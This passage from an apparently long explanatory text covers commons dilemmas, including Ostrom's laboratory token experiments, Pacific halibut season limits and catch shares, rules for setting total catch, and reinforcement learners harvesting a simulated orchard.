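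Amir and Nannerup describe efficiency in the fishing game as U-shaped. It is highest when countries know only the starting stock and the date, lowest when each catches a percentage of the current stock, and possibly at its highest again when they remember everything. Memory makes this higher efficiency possible but does not guarantee it, because catching 35.5% each is still an equilibrium when both countries have perfect memories. The announced catches also remain a Nash equilibrium when the countries may use any rule, because each country's schedule is a best reply to the other's. But they are no longer a sensible prediction once each country expects the other to reconsider after the stock changes. Allowing more strategies can therefore restore cooperation or undermine it, depending on which responses it adds and which equilibrium the players reach.

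## Human players in laboratory commons

Many games with a shared resource have both wasteful and restrained equilibria, so theory alone often cannot predict what people will do. Economists have therefore had volunteers play such games for money. *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource* (Walker, Gardner and Ostrom, 1990) and *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) began with a resource that returns in full every round, so one round's harvest does not affect the next. In later experiments, the stock carried over from one round to the next.

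### The token game

Each of eight players receives the same number of tokens every round and divides them between two investments. The first is safe and pays 5 cents per token. The second is the shared resource, which pays out 23X − 0.25X² cents if the players invest X tokens in it altogether. The players split this payout in proportion to the tokens they put in. Each token in the resource therefore earns 23 − 0.25X cents, so this is the straight-line commons game with eight players. After each round, the players learn the total invested, but not who invested what.

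Each token in the pool would have earned 5 cents in the safe investment, so the group's surplus from X tokens is 18X − 0.25X² cents, which peaks at 324 cents when X = 36. A player with x tokens in the pool stops adding more when 18 − 0.25X − 0.25x = 0, which puts the equilibrium at X = 64, or 8 tokens each. The surplus is then 128 cents, 39.5% of the maximum. At 72 tokens, the pool pays no more than the safe investment, so the surplus is zero. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) reports the same totals of 36 and 64 tokens.

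The experimenters report a group's yield as a percentage of the maximum surplus, a measure that is sensitive to changes in investment. A group that cuts its investment by 16%, from 64 tokens to 54, raises its yield from 39.5% to 75%. Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource*, points out that results from this game are not directly comparable with those of a later communication experiment, because one team measured surplus and the other effort.

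### A cap above the equilibrium

Each player receives 10 tokens a round in one version of the game and 25 in the other. This is an action restriction, since players can't invest more tokens than they have. Both versions allow the equilibrium investment of 8 tokens, so the theory predicts the same result for both. A cap would change the equilibrium only if it were below 8. With a cap of 5, for example, all eight players would invest 5 tokens, and the group would earn 320 of the possible 324 cents.

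*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports an average yield of 37% with 10 tokens and −3% with 25. The 10-token groups came close to the predicted total, while the 25-token groups did slightly worse than if they had never used the pool. Their yields were far below the prediction in the early rounds and began to approach it only later.

Individual players rarely chose 8 tokens in either version. Investment rose until the return collapsed, then fell, and then rose again. Several players told the experimenters afterwards that their rule of thumb was to invest more if the pool had paid over 5 cents per token in the last round, and less if it had paid under 5. Some players with 10 tokens invested all of them whenever the return was above 5. Players who follow this rule respond only to the average return and ignore the loss that an extra token causes to the others. This is the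 behaviour that Gordon's theory of open access assumes and that Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) set out to test. Investment under this rule would settle, if at all, at 72 tokens in total, with no surplus left.

Players who calculated better could also have had trouble settling on a stable total. Suppose all eight start at 7 tokens and each then chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round. In the second round, each would want to invest 11.5. With a cap of 10 tokens per player, the total rises to 80, then drops to 8, and keeps alternating between the two. With a cap of 25, it ends up alternating between 0 and 200. Compared with the safe investment, the group loses 160 cents when the total is 80 and 6,400 when it is 200. The total would settle at 64 if players moved less than about 44% of the way towards their best reply each round, or if they took turns to revise.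 The cap doesn't change where these players end up, but it limits how much players can lose if they all switch fully to their best reply at once.

It also limits the damage from a single mistake. If seven players invest 8 tokens each and the eighth invests 10, the surplus falls from 128 cents to 99. If the eighth invests 25, it falls to −182. Swings in total investment also reduce the yield, so a group that alternates between 54 and 74 tokens gets a yield of only 32%, even though it averages the equilibrium total of 64.

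The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the cap, because players with more tokens also have more safe income. Moving from the equilibrium to the optimum would earn each player another 24.5 cents in both versions, but that is 37% more with 10 tokens and only 17% more with 25, so the richer players may have had less reason to care. Simulations by Peter Deadman, which Ostrom describes, suggest that the gap can be explained without this difference in incentive. Deadman programmed artificial agents with rules of thumb like those of the human players. The details varied with the mix of rules, but the agents consistently produced the same swings and difference between versions as the human players. With 10 tokens they performed near the equilibrium, and with 25 their yield was close to zero.

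### Talk and fines

In the communication experiments, groups first played ten rounds in silence. Before each later round they discussed what to do face to face, then returned to their terminals and decided in private. Nobody could enforce an agreement, and the players still saw only the group's total. The standard theory therefore predicts that discussion would not change their decisions.

| What the group could do | Yield, 10 tokens | Yield, 25 tokens | Decisions that broke an agreement |
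|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 37% | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | nearly 100% | 62% | 5% with 10 tokens, 13% with 25 |
| Fine each other, without talk | – | 39%, with no net gain after costs | – |
| Talk once, then fine each other | – | 85%, or 69% after costs | – |
| Talk and adopt its own fines | – | 93%, or 90% after costs | 4% |
| Talk but adopt no fines | – | 56% | 42% |

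The effect of repeated talk is too large to be due to practice, because groups that could not talk moved only towards the equilibrium yield of 39.5% as they gained experience. Ostrom reports that players used the discussions to work out the best joint plan and promise to follow it. When total investment was too high, they scolded the unknown offender with remarks like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Offenders then tended to return to the agreed amount. The 5% defection rate is based on 368 decisions, equivalent to 46 rounds with eight players, so it comes from only a handful of groups.

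The cap may explain why agreements held better with 10 tokens. It limits what a player can gain by cheating on a restrained group, although it does not bind at the equilibrium. Suppose the group agrees on the optimum, an average of 4.5 tokens each, which gives every player a surplus of 40.5 cents. If the other seven keep the agreement, a player does best by investing about 20 tokens, which raises the cheat's surplus to 102.5 cents. A player with only 10 tokens can get at most 76 cents. The cap also reduces the others' losses, from about 17 cents each when the cheat invests 20 tokens to about 6 cents when the cheat invests 10.

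The experiments with fines used only the 25-token version, where defection was more common. Players saw each other's individual investments and could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. The standard theory predicts that nobody will pay, because everyone benefits when an overuser is fined. If a fine persuaded someone to go from 25 tokens back to 8 while the others stayed at 8, each of the seven others would gain 34 cents in the next round. The player who paid the fee would more than recover it, but the other six would gain the same amount without paying.

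Players fined each other anyway, and did so more often when the fee was low or the fine was large relative to it. Most fines went to the players who had invested the most. A few went to low investors, apparently as revenge by players who had been fined and guessed who had done it. When players could fine each other but not talk, the yield rose to 39%, but the fees and fines used up the entire gain. When they could also hold a single discussion beforehand, the yield rose to 69% after subtracting these costs, slightly above the 62% for groups that could talk before every round but could not fine.

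In the most successful experiments, the experimenters invited back six groups who knew the game and let them decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much to invest. Four groups adopted fines of between 10 cents and a dollar, and rarely had to use them. The two groups that decided against fines broke their agreements ten times as often. The difference between 93% with fines and 56% without doesn't isolate the effect of fines, because the groups chose whether to have them, and the four that did may have been better at reaching agreements in general.

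Most of the players in the original experiments were university students. Juan Camilo Cardenas ran similar experiments in rural Colombia with more than 200 villagers who used local forests, and Ostrom reports that their results were broadly the same as in the original experiments, both with and without talk. In another experiment, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis let people from five villages talk after ten silent rounds. In five other villages, they announced a rule against spending more than the optimal time in the forest, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the rule harvested more than those who could talk.

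At that inspection rate, a fine deters a purely selfish player only if it is more than 16 times the gain from cheating. Ostrom cites the experiment as evidence that outside regulation can crowd out voluntary restraint. But the experiment compared a weakly enforced rule with conversation, so it cannot show whether the rule was worse than no rule.

There is also some evidence that behaviour in such games carries over to real harvesting. Fehr and Leibbrandt had fishers on a lake in north-eastern Brazil play a related game, in which players contribute to a common fund. Those who contributed more also fished with wider-meshed nets, which let young fish escape.

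### When the stock carries over

In the token game, a bad round costs players money but leaves the resource intact. Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, let players destroy the resource permanently. Wherever equilibrium play carried a significant risk of destruction, the players destroyed the resource every time, usually quickly. In another version, one equilibrium was completely safe and gave the players nearly the best possible return, but they did not settle on it.

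Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, had people play Levhari and Mirman's fishing game in the laboratory. Players could have sustained efficient harvests with strategies that depend on past behaviour, but they found it hard to cooperate even when the gains were large. The most common behaviour fitted Markov strategies, which depend only on the current stock, though less so as the incentive to cooperate grew.

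This does not prove that the players ignored the past. A player with a trigger strategy who meets a greedy partner in the first round will punish from then on, and if the punishment is to play the Markov equilibrium, that player will look the same as one who ignores the past. To tell them apart, researchers need to observe how a player treats partners who have shown restraint as well as partners who have not.

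Other experiments suggest that people do respond to both the past and the stock. In *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (2015), the basic game is a prisoner's dilemma with two possible states and no fixed end. Each player's choice affects the partner's payoff in the current round and the state in the next. When both effects were strong, most players cooperated efficiently by responding to what their partner had done. When the experimenters removed either effect, more players responded to the state alone, as the Markov equilibrium predicts. Giving players more states also had this result, but adding a little random noise did not.

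These results help explain why cooperation was difficult in the fishing game. It has many stock levels, and players affect each other only through the stock, so one player's choice has no immediate effect on another's payoff. Both features made Markov play more common in the two-state game. Poor foresight seems a less likely explanation, because Vespa and Wilson, in *Experimenting with the Transition Rule in Dynamic Games*, found that players readily took into account whether current choices or chance determined the next state.

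Memoryless play does not always lead to overuse. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of players harvested a renewable stock in continuous time. The game had several equilibria, and the pairs settled at different steady states. Simple rules of thumb led to stocks about as high as in the best equilibrium, whereas the rules of thumb in the token game led to overuse. One difference is that a depleted renewable stock stays low long enough to keep warning players, while the return in the token game recovers as soon as players cut back. The experiments did not compare the two games directly, and the token game also had eight players instead of two. Players with aggressive strategies were sensitive to the initial stock, so the same people might do better or worse in a fishery depending on its condition when they took it over.

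Whether players preserve a shared resource also depends on how fast it regrows. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* analyses a game in which selfish players deplete a slow-growing resource but, in equilibrium, preserve one that regrows fast enough, so the dilemma disappears. In the laboratory, groups succeeded only when regrowth was fast and enough members had shown beforehand, in a separate task, that they would follow a rule even when doing so left them worse off.

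### The chance of another round

Punishment can deter only players who expect the game to continue. If players know which round is last, no threat can deter cheating in that round, and the same reasoning then undermines the threat in the round before. This reasoning fails if there is always some chance of another round, and the cap in the token game then matters even in theory. Suppose the players agree on the optimum and return to 8 tokens each forever once anyone cheats. This threat deters cheating if the chance of another round is at least 59% when each player has 10 tokens. With 25 tokens each, the chance must be at least 72%, because players gain more from cheating.

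People seem to respond to the chance that a game will continue, though they rarely threaten to punish forever. Ostrom reports that players in the token experiments did not do so, and she and her colleagues found no example of it in the field cases they coded. *Averting Depletion in a Two-Player Common Pool Resource Game* (Bonfrisco, Russell and colleagues, 2024) describes a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which Pedro Dal Bó tested the effect of the chance itself. Some pairs knew that they would play 1, 2 or 4 rounds. For others, a die decided after each round whether to continue, with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4, which gives the same average lengths. Players cooperated more when the die decided, and more when the chance of continuing was higher.

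Bonfrisco and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in a shared resource of 100 units. The resource refilled if two players together took no more than half. If they took more, it could never grow back above what was left. Suppose each player takes 25 units a round and the chance of another round is always p. Each can then expect a total of 25/(1 − p) units. If the resource is split in proportion to demands, a player who asks for all 100 units while the other asks for 25 would get 80. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if p is at least 11/16, or about 69%, which is the threshold that Bonfrisco and colleagues tested.

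Their experiment did not match this calculation because they announced a new random probability p of another round, between 0 and 100%, before every round. A player who expects later announcements to average 50% values lasting cooperation at 25 + 50p units. Even when another round is certain, this is only 75 units, less than the 80 from taking everything. The announced probabilities were also fictitious, and each game continued until the pair had exhausted the resource, after five rounds on average.

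The 58 pairs, all students or alumni of one London university, were not significantly more likely to cooperate when the announced chance was above 69%. Bonfrisco and colleagues did find more conditional cooperation above that threshold, but this is weak evidence about behaviour because they coded each choice by whether it fitted an equilibrium, and their definition of equilibrium play changes at 69%. The players also had little to lose by being generous, since their points had no cash value.

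Two other results do not depend on the threshold. Of the cooperative choices, 82% were conditional on what the other player had done, which again suggests that people take history into account. Players who sat in separate rooms took 21% more per round than those who could see each other, although neither group could discuss its choices.

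## Fisheries under season limits and quotas

Players in the laboratory could choose only how much to invest or harvest. A fishing crew also chooses its boat, gear and fishing days, so a regulator who limits one of these choices leaves the others open. The consequences are well documented for Pacific halibut, a large flatfish that crews catch on long lines of baited hooks. Canada and the United States have managed the fishery jointly since 1923 through what is now the International Pacific Halibut Commission.

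### How the halibut season shrank

From 1932 the Halibut Commission set a limit on the total catch, opened the season, and closed it when the fleet reached the limit. *Regulations of the Pacific Halibut Fishery, 1977–1992* (Hoag, Peltonen and Sadorus, 1993) reports that until 1976 the season in the main areas lasted at least 30 days and often more than 200. The crews helped to keep it long through a voluntary "lay-up" programme, in which they followed their own rules to spread fishing over the season. Newcomers and part-time fishermen ignored these rules, and the programme ended after the 1976 season. The crews could not keep outsiders out, so they lacked the clear boundaries that Ostrom found in commons that lasted.

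In 1979 Canada and the United States began to close their waters to each other's boats. Canada limited its fleet to 435 licensed vessels, but the United States let anyone join, and 4,270 American boats were landing halibut by 1990. Crews also adopted better navigation equipment and circle hooks, which caught more fish. By 1988 the fleet needed only a few days to catch the total limit in most areas. A shortage of halibut doesn't explain the short seasons, because the limit had risen from 22 million pounds in 1977 to almost 74 million in 1988.

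The *Los Angeles Times* (1992) described a fishery in which crews had two days a year to earn their living from halibut. Steve Hoag, by then the Halibut Commission's assistant director, told the paper, "It's chaotic, it's crazy, it's blood and guts." Arne Fuglvog, an Alaskan fisherman interviewed for PBS's *Management, Overfishing, & Alaskan Halibut*, recalled setting as much gear as possible in the 24 or 48 hours available. In bad weather crews often failed to recover all of it, and the lost hooks kept killing fish. The Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission adds that small boats were in danger when an opening coincided with rough seas, and that the glut forced buyers to freeze the fish, which lowered the price.

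The Halibut Commission responded with more rules. From 1980 it barred halibut crews from fishing for other species in the 72 hours before an opening, partly because some had used that time to look for halibut. In 1987 it banned automated hook strippers, machines that saved time by tearing the hook out of the fish's mouth. Undersized halibut that crews threw back after using a stripper died three times as often as those released by hand.

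That same year, after two 24-hour openings, 3.8 million pounds of the catch limit remained in one area and 4.7 million in another, but the fleet was catching too much per day to allow a third 24-hour opening. The Halibut Commission allowed a 12-hour opening in one of the areas and capped each boat's catch at 25,000 pounds, then at 20,000 in a later opening. Small boats could not carry that much, so the cap restricted only the large ones, and their crews complained. From 1988 there were separate caps for eight classes of boat length.

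The worsening race for halibut had a limited effect on the stock, which the limit on the total catch could still protect. In 1981 the fleet took more in one opening in one area than the limit for that area and its neighbour combined. But Hoag and colleagues also report that the stock grew sharply in the early 1980s, when the Halibut Commission kept catches below what the stock could replace.

### Why the race speeds up

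Homans and Wilen (1997) explain this pattern in *A Model of Regulated Open Access Resource Use*, with a model fitted to the halibut fishery. In their model, regulators choose a total catch that keeps the stock safe, then set the season short enough that the existing fleet can't exceed it. Boats join until the profit is gone. A larger fleet forces regulators to shorten the season, and the length of the season affects how many boats join, so the model determines fleet size, season length, catch and stock together.

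In a simple version, X fish are in the sea when the season opens, and each of E boats catches a fraction q of the remaining fish per day. After T days, the fleet has caught

X(1 − e^(−qET)).

To catch a total of Q, the fleet therefore needs ET = ln(X/(X − Q))/q boat-days, whether a few boats fish for months or many fish for a week. If the catch sells at a price p, each day at sea costs v per boat and owning a boat costs f per year, entry stops when

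pQ − vET − fE = 0.

In the earlier example, a stock of 50 grows by 20, so X is 70 and the safe catch is 20. If each boat catches 0.01% of the remaining fish per day, a fleet of any size needs 3,365 boat-days to take that catch and bring the stock back to 50. Suppose the catch sells for $2 million, each boat-day at sea costs $200, and each boat costs another $10,000 a year. Seventeen boats could take the catch in 198 days and make a total profit of $1.16 million. With open entry, this profit attracts more boats until there are 133, which finish in 25 days and make no profit.

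Better hooks make this worse. If they double each boat's daily catch rate, the same catch takes half as many boat-days, and a fleet of seventeen would save the cost of the other half. Under open entry, the saving instead attracts more boats until the fleet reaches 166, the season falls to 10 days, and the profit is again zero. Gordon's open-access fishery also ended with no profit, but its stock was depleted. Here the regulator has saved the stock, but the competing boats waste the money the fishery could have earned.

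When the number of boats is limited, crews can still compete in other ways. Canada's halibut fleet stopped growing in 1979, but Hoag and colleagues report that it kept becoming more efficient. *Open access fisheries utilization with an endogenous regulatory structure* extends Homans and Wilen's model and compares three ways of holding a fleet to the same total catch. The three methods lead to different fleet sizes, season lengths and daily catches per boat, and in some cases the fishery never reaches an equilibrium. A regulator can therefore influence what crews compete over without changing the total catch.

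In recreational fisheries, by contrast, regulators often limit what each angler may keep but not how many people may fish. According to *Harvest Control in Open-Access Sport Fisheries*, these bag limits typically fail to control the total harvest. The cap of 5 in the four-agent fishery similarly failed once a fifth agent arrived.

### Individual shares of the catch

With catch shares, the regulator still sets the total catch but divides it in advance among boats, people or groups. The most common kind in rich countries is the individual transferable quota, which the holder can sell. A crew entitled to 1% of the catch can take it in March or October, so it gains nothing by fishing before other crews.

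Canada introduced individual quotas for halibut in 1991, dividing the catch into 435 parts according to each vessel's size and past landings. In 1992 the season ran from 8 March to 31 October. Some boats went over their quotas in the first year, and in September managers feared that the fleet would exceed its total limit, but it stayed below the limit in both years. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research which found that the quotas raised the share of halibut that Canadian wholesalers sold fresh from 42% to 94%, and increased Canadian halibut's price advantage over Alaskan halibut from 15% to 70%. Alaskan crews were still racing for the same species, which makes the comparison more convincing than one of Canadian prices before and after the change.

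Alaska followed in 1995, with a season of about eight months. The *Federal Register* (1995) records that the government repealed three restrictions from the open-access years because quotas had made them unnecessary. The International Pacific Halibut Commission's *1995 Annual Report* credits the new programme with less waste, calmer openings and higher prices. Landings along the whole coast fell to 43.8 million pounds, the lowest in eleven years, but much of the drop in Alaska came from a lower catch limit. According to the Entry Commission's *Changes in Landing Patterns by State*, quota holders there also left 5.3 million pounds of their allowance uncaught, some perhaps because they were still learning to use the new system.

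*Slowing the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) covers 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares, so its results don't depend on a single fishery that could be a special case. The researchers matched each fishery with a similar one that did not adopt catch shares at the same time, and compared how the timing of catches changed in the two. Birkenbach reports in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* that fleets with catch shares took on average about one month longer to land 80% of their annual catch.

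The season became shorter in a few fisheries, mostly those for cheaper fish that crews caught alongside more valuable species. Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018), reports that in New England, for example, the cod season lengthened while the haddock season shortened. A crew with quotas for both may catch the cheaper fish quickly to leave time for the expensive one, so a shorter season need not mean that the race to fish has returned. In a simulation of the New England fleet by Birkenbach, Lee and Smith (2024), catch shares led to longer and more even seasons overall, somewhat higher revenue and fewer closures than the older controls did.

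The evidence on prices is mixed. Birkenbach and colleagues looked at the same 39 fisheries again and found that prices tended to rise for species that crews could sell fresh. Prices fell for some other species, perhaps because crews now fished when their costs were lowest. Slower fishing can therefore benefit crews by lowering their costs, even if their fish sells for less.

### Do shares protect the stock?

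Season length shows whether crews are racing, but not whether fish survive. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined survival using catch records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, including 121 that had adopted individual transferable quotas or variants of them. A fishery counted as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch so far. By this definition, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, but the proportion was about half as high among those with quotas as among the rest.

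This gap in collapse rates could exist even if quotas did nothing, because governments may have introduced them in fisheries that were already healthier. Most of the 121 quota fisheries were also in a few regions, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello and colleagues therefore compared quota fisheries with others matched by ecosystem, genus or species. A gap of about 7 percentage points remained, and it widened by 0.4 to 0.5 points with each year under quotas. This roughly offset the trend in fisheries without quotas, where the share that had collapsed rose by about half a point a year. The yearly effect is the better evidence for quotas, since the 7-point gap may still reflect which fisheries adopt them.

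Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, doubt that the matching solved the problem. Governments may adopt quotas when a fishery is profitable, because there is more to share out, or as an emergency measure when it is failing. Isaksen and Richter found that fisheries with and without quotas had followed different trends before adoption. They added controls that changed over time and used whether a country had quota systems for forests, water, hunting or pollution to predict whether it would adopt them for fish. Such systems reflect a government's general preference for quotas and should have little to do with the health of a particular fish stock. That assumption is plausible but hard to prove, since a government that manages its forests well may also manage its fish well in ways the controls don't capture.

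In estimates that control for factors that change over time, quotas reduced the probability of collapse by about 7–8% on average. The reduction took a decade to appear, then grew from about 7% after fifteen years to 21% after twenty-six. It was larger where holders could sell their quotas, where property rights in general were secure, and for species that reproduce quickly.

Measurements of fish stocks give weaker support. For the small group of fisheries with stock estimates, Isaksen and Richter found a similar pattern but could not distinguish it from chance. They found an effect in a larger set of simulated stocks, but these came from the same catch data, so they add little independent evidence. Earlier studies they review found that stocks sometimes rose and sometimes fell after quotas began, or that quotas made catches steadier without changing the average. One later study may reconcile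 these results, since it found that quotas helped overfished stocks but made no difference to healthy ones.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a modest effect. Costello and colleagues argue that quota holders have an incentive to look after the stock because a healthier fishery makes their quota more valuable. But a crew with 1% of the quota still receives only about 1% of the later gain from any fish it leaves in the sea, so someone has to set the total catch low enough and enforce it. Holders may at least lobby for a sensible total. Isaksen and Richter stress that the size of the total matters most, and criticise Costello and colleagues for not separating the effect of the total from the effect of dividing it among holders.

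### What quotas leave open

A quota usually counts only the fish that a crew lands, so the crew has a reason to throw back small or damaged fish and save its allowance for better ones. Crews racing for fish also discard some, because they have no time to avoid the wrong species or sizes. Which effect is larger depends on the fishery and on how closely inspectors watch. The Environmental Defense Fund (2012), an American group that campaigns for catch shares, describes a report that discards fell by 66% in the decade after catch shares were introduced. A before-and-after figure from an advocate is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that quotas must increase discarding.

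A more serious objection is that when holders can sell their quotas, the most efficient firms tend to buy them up. This reduces the surplus of boats that the race to fish created, but it also eliminates jobs. Birkenbach notes that New England's fishing industry consolidated in this way, while the Pacific groundfish programme includes rules to prevent it. The Environmental Defense Fund acknowledges in its report that smaller ports in some regions lost landings. Isaksen and Richter note that fewer owners may find it easier to cooperate, but that crews who lease quota from absentee owners may care less about the stock. *Taking Stock of Catch Shares* calls for rigorous measurement of the effects on employment and on who receives the money, so the evidence for gains in efficiency is stronger than the evidence on who benefits from them.

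Quotas also don't restrict boats outside the programme. The Pulitzer Center reports that trawlers fishing for other species off Alaska still kill millions of pounds of halibut a year. In 1990 Canada's members of the Halibut Commission refused to approve any catch limits in American waters until the two countries agreed on how to reduce such losses, and the governments had to adopt that year's rules separately.

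### Three rules for setting the total

Catch shares divide the total catch but do not determine its size. A regulator can set the total at a fixed amount, at a fixed share of the stock, or at whatever exceeds a minimum stock, with no fishing below that minimum. In the earlier example, where K is 100 and r is 0.8, all three rules can produce the maximum sustainable yield of 20 at a stock of 50, but their results differ when something goes wrong. To produce that yield, the fixed share is 40%, and the minimum is 50, which the regulator compares with the stock after regrowth.

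| Rule | If a bad season cuts the stock from 50 to 40 | If managers overestimate the fish by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 20 every round | The stock runs out in the twelfth round | They set the catch at 24, and the stock runs out in the eighth round |
| Catch 40% of the stock | Catches fall to 16, then recover gradually with the stock | They really take 48%; the stock settles at 40 and the catch at 19.2 |
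| Catch whatever exceeds 50 | The catch is 9.2 for one round, then 20 again | The stock settles at 38.5 and the catch at 18.9 |

A fixed catch of 24 and a share of 48% take the same amount in the first round, because 48% of 50 is 24. In the second round the stock is down to 46, so the share rule takes 22.1 while the fixed rule still takes 24. Under the share rule, the catch keeps falling until it matches regrowth. A share h leads to a stock of K(1 − h/r), so a share of 60% still leaves a stock of 25 and a catch of 15. The share rule wipes out the stock only if the share is at least as large as the growth rate r, which is 80% here. For a slow-growing species with r = 0.1, a share of 10% would be enough.

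A fixed catch needs no yearly survey, which is useful if counting fish is expensive. The stock can also survive moderate shocks if the regulator sets the catch well below the maximum. At a catch of 18 per round, the stock tends towards 65.8 and recovers from any drop that leaves it above 34.2. Below that level, it declines to exhaustion unless somebody changes the rule. A catch of 20 per round leaves no margin for such drops.

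The minimum-stock rule brings the fish back fastest, but it makes catches uneven. If the stock drops to 20, crews catch nothing in the next round and only 0.4 in the one after. After a milder drop to 40, they catch about as much over the first five rounds as under the share rule, 89 against 90, but one of those rounds is very poor. Survey errors also have a greater effect. When there are 70 fish in the sea, an estimate 10% too high raises the permitted catch from 20 to 27, or 35%, while under the share rule it raises the catch by only 10%.

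Hoag and colleagues report that the Halibut Commission has set its limits as a fixed share of the estimated stock since 1985. Before the 1980s, it adjusted them according to how much crews caught for a given amount of effort, assuming that a higher catch rate meant more fish. Better hooks raise that rate even if the stock is unchanged, so crews that improve their gear to outfish each other can also lead the Commission to overestimate the stock.

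## Reinforcement learners in a simulated orchard and fishery

Reinforcement learners can discover what a rule means for them only by trial and error, whereas fishing crews can read a new rule and plan around it before the season opens. In 2017 Perolat and colleagues put twelve such learners in a simulated orchard where they could overharvest and drive each other away. The agents were tiny by later standards, but researchers still test new learning methods in versions of the orchard.

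### The rules of the orchard

The orchard is a grid where agents move around and earn a reward for each apple they collect. A collected apple can regrow only while other apples remain within two squares of its spot, and the probability of regrowth depends on how many of these nearby apples there are.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
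|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Each apple an agent picks can therefore slow the regrowth around it. In a simplified patch of ten spots that all count as neighbours, if five apples are left, each of the five empty spots has a 10% chance of regrowing an apple at each step, so one grows back every two steps on average. If two are left, each of the eight empty spots has a 1% chance, and an apple grows back every twelve or thirteen steps on average. Regrowth is highest at an intermediate stock, as in logistic growth. A patch that loses its last apple stays bare until the end of the episode, a run of about 1,000 steps after which the orchard resets.

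At each step an agent can move, turn, stand still or fire a "time-out beam" five squares wide. An agent hit by the beam disappears from the orchard for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the attacker spends time aiming instead of collecting, and the target can't collect until it returns.

The agents learned by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers) to estimate rewards. The network's input was a picture of the squares around the agent at the present moment, with all rivals shown in the same red, so an agent could not base its decisions on who had taken what. This ruled out trigger strategies, so the design in effect already restricted the policy class.

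The agents were also impatient. They valued a reward 1% less for each step of delay, so an apple 500 steps away was worth less than a hundredth of an immediate one. But impatience alone does not explain what followed, since a lone agent learned to harvest a small orchard sustainably.

### From random walking to conflict

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful because the agents were bad at collecting them. They moved at random, spread out over the orchard and picked apples when they came across them. They soon stopped using the beam, since removing a rival gained them nothing when apples were so plentiful. Perolat and colleagues call this phase "naïvety". The total harvest was then close to its highest level in the whole experiment.

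Further learning reduced the harvest. Each agent had become better at gathering apples, heading for the densest patches and stripping them, so about halfway through each episode there were no apples left to regrow from. At the low point of this "tragedy" phase, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when they moved at random. Rewards would also have fallen if the agents had simply learned badly, so Perolat and colleagues tracked when in the episode the agents collected their apples.

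The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 episodes. Once apples were scarce, using the beam became worthwhile, because an agent that removed a rival could take the apples the rival would have taken. The agents first learned to fire it when almost no apples were left, and later fired it when apples were more plentiful. In this "maturity" phase, the harvest rose slightly above its original level and the stock lasted to the end of the episode.

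Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer agents harvesting at any one time. If each of the twelve agents spends 25 of every 100 steps in time-out, for example, an average of nine are left in the orchard. Most of the human players who paid for fines in the token experiments were punishing overuse, but the agents were not, because they could not see who had overharvested. As the harvest rose, there was also a steady fall in what Perolat and colleagues call peace, the average number of agents not in time-out.

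### Taking the beam away

Perolat and colleagues tested a ban on attacking others by training the agents with the beam disabled. The agents then frequently emptied the orchard before the end of the episode, and at the end of training their average harvest time was considerably earlier than in the experiment with the beam.

The ban removed the conflict, but it also took away the agents' only means of keeping others out, and every agent could still harvest as much as it liked. The orchard became like Hardin's pasture, where no herdsman can keep the others' animals off the grass. A cap on the number of apples each agent could take would have restricted harmful harvesting directly, whereas the ban restricted an action that had been limiting the harm as a side effect.

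In another version, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent learned to guard a small territory, drive the others out and harvest sustainably inside it. It covered less ground than the other eleven but collected more apples. The others generally stripped the rest of the orchard. Like the sole owner of a fishery, the agent with the beam got nearly all of the regrowth from the apples it spared.

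Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam again and added walls that divided the orchard into regions. The easier a region was to defend, the more unequal the harvests became. When each region had only one entrance, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if apples grew more densely in one region. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning early gave no such advantage.

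*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents, includes later versions of the walled orchard. In one version, defending a room of apples takes two agents. Each needs a partner that will help guard the entrance and also leave enough apples for the supply to regrow, so keeping others out requires cooperation. Its designers warn that this solution can also produce inequality.

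### Would agents give up the beam?

Perolat and colleagues also examined whether an agent would do better with or without the beam. They mixed agents that had learned to use it with agents that had not, in different proportions in the same orchard, and plotted the average harvest of each kind. This plot is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test games that includes common-pool problems, also uses such diagrams to identify social dilemmas.

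After 3,000 episodes of training, beam users did better than non-users in every mix of the two. Using the beam was therefore the dominant choice, and in the only Nash equilibrium all twelve agents used it. But the total harvest was highest with five users and seven non-users. No agent would choose to be one of the seven, so a regulator who wanted this outcome would have to limit the number of beams, as Canada limited the number of halibut boats.

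The incentives were different earlier in training. After 500 episodes, each additional agent without the beam reduced every other agent's harvest. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents lacked the beam, each further one reduced the harvest of the others without it but increased that of the beam users. The best number of beams could therefore change after a regulator had set it early in training. The diagrams also don't show how agents would adapt to a different number of beams, because each agent's policy stays fixed during the comparison.

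### Smaller and larger networks

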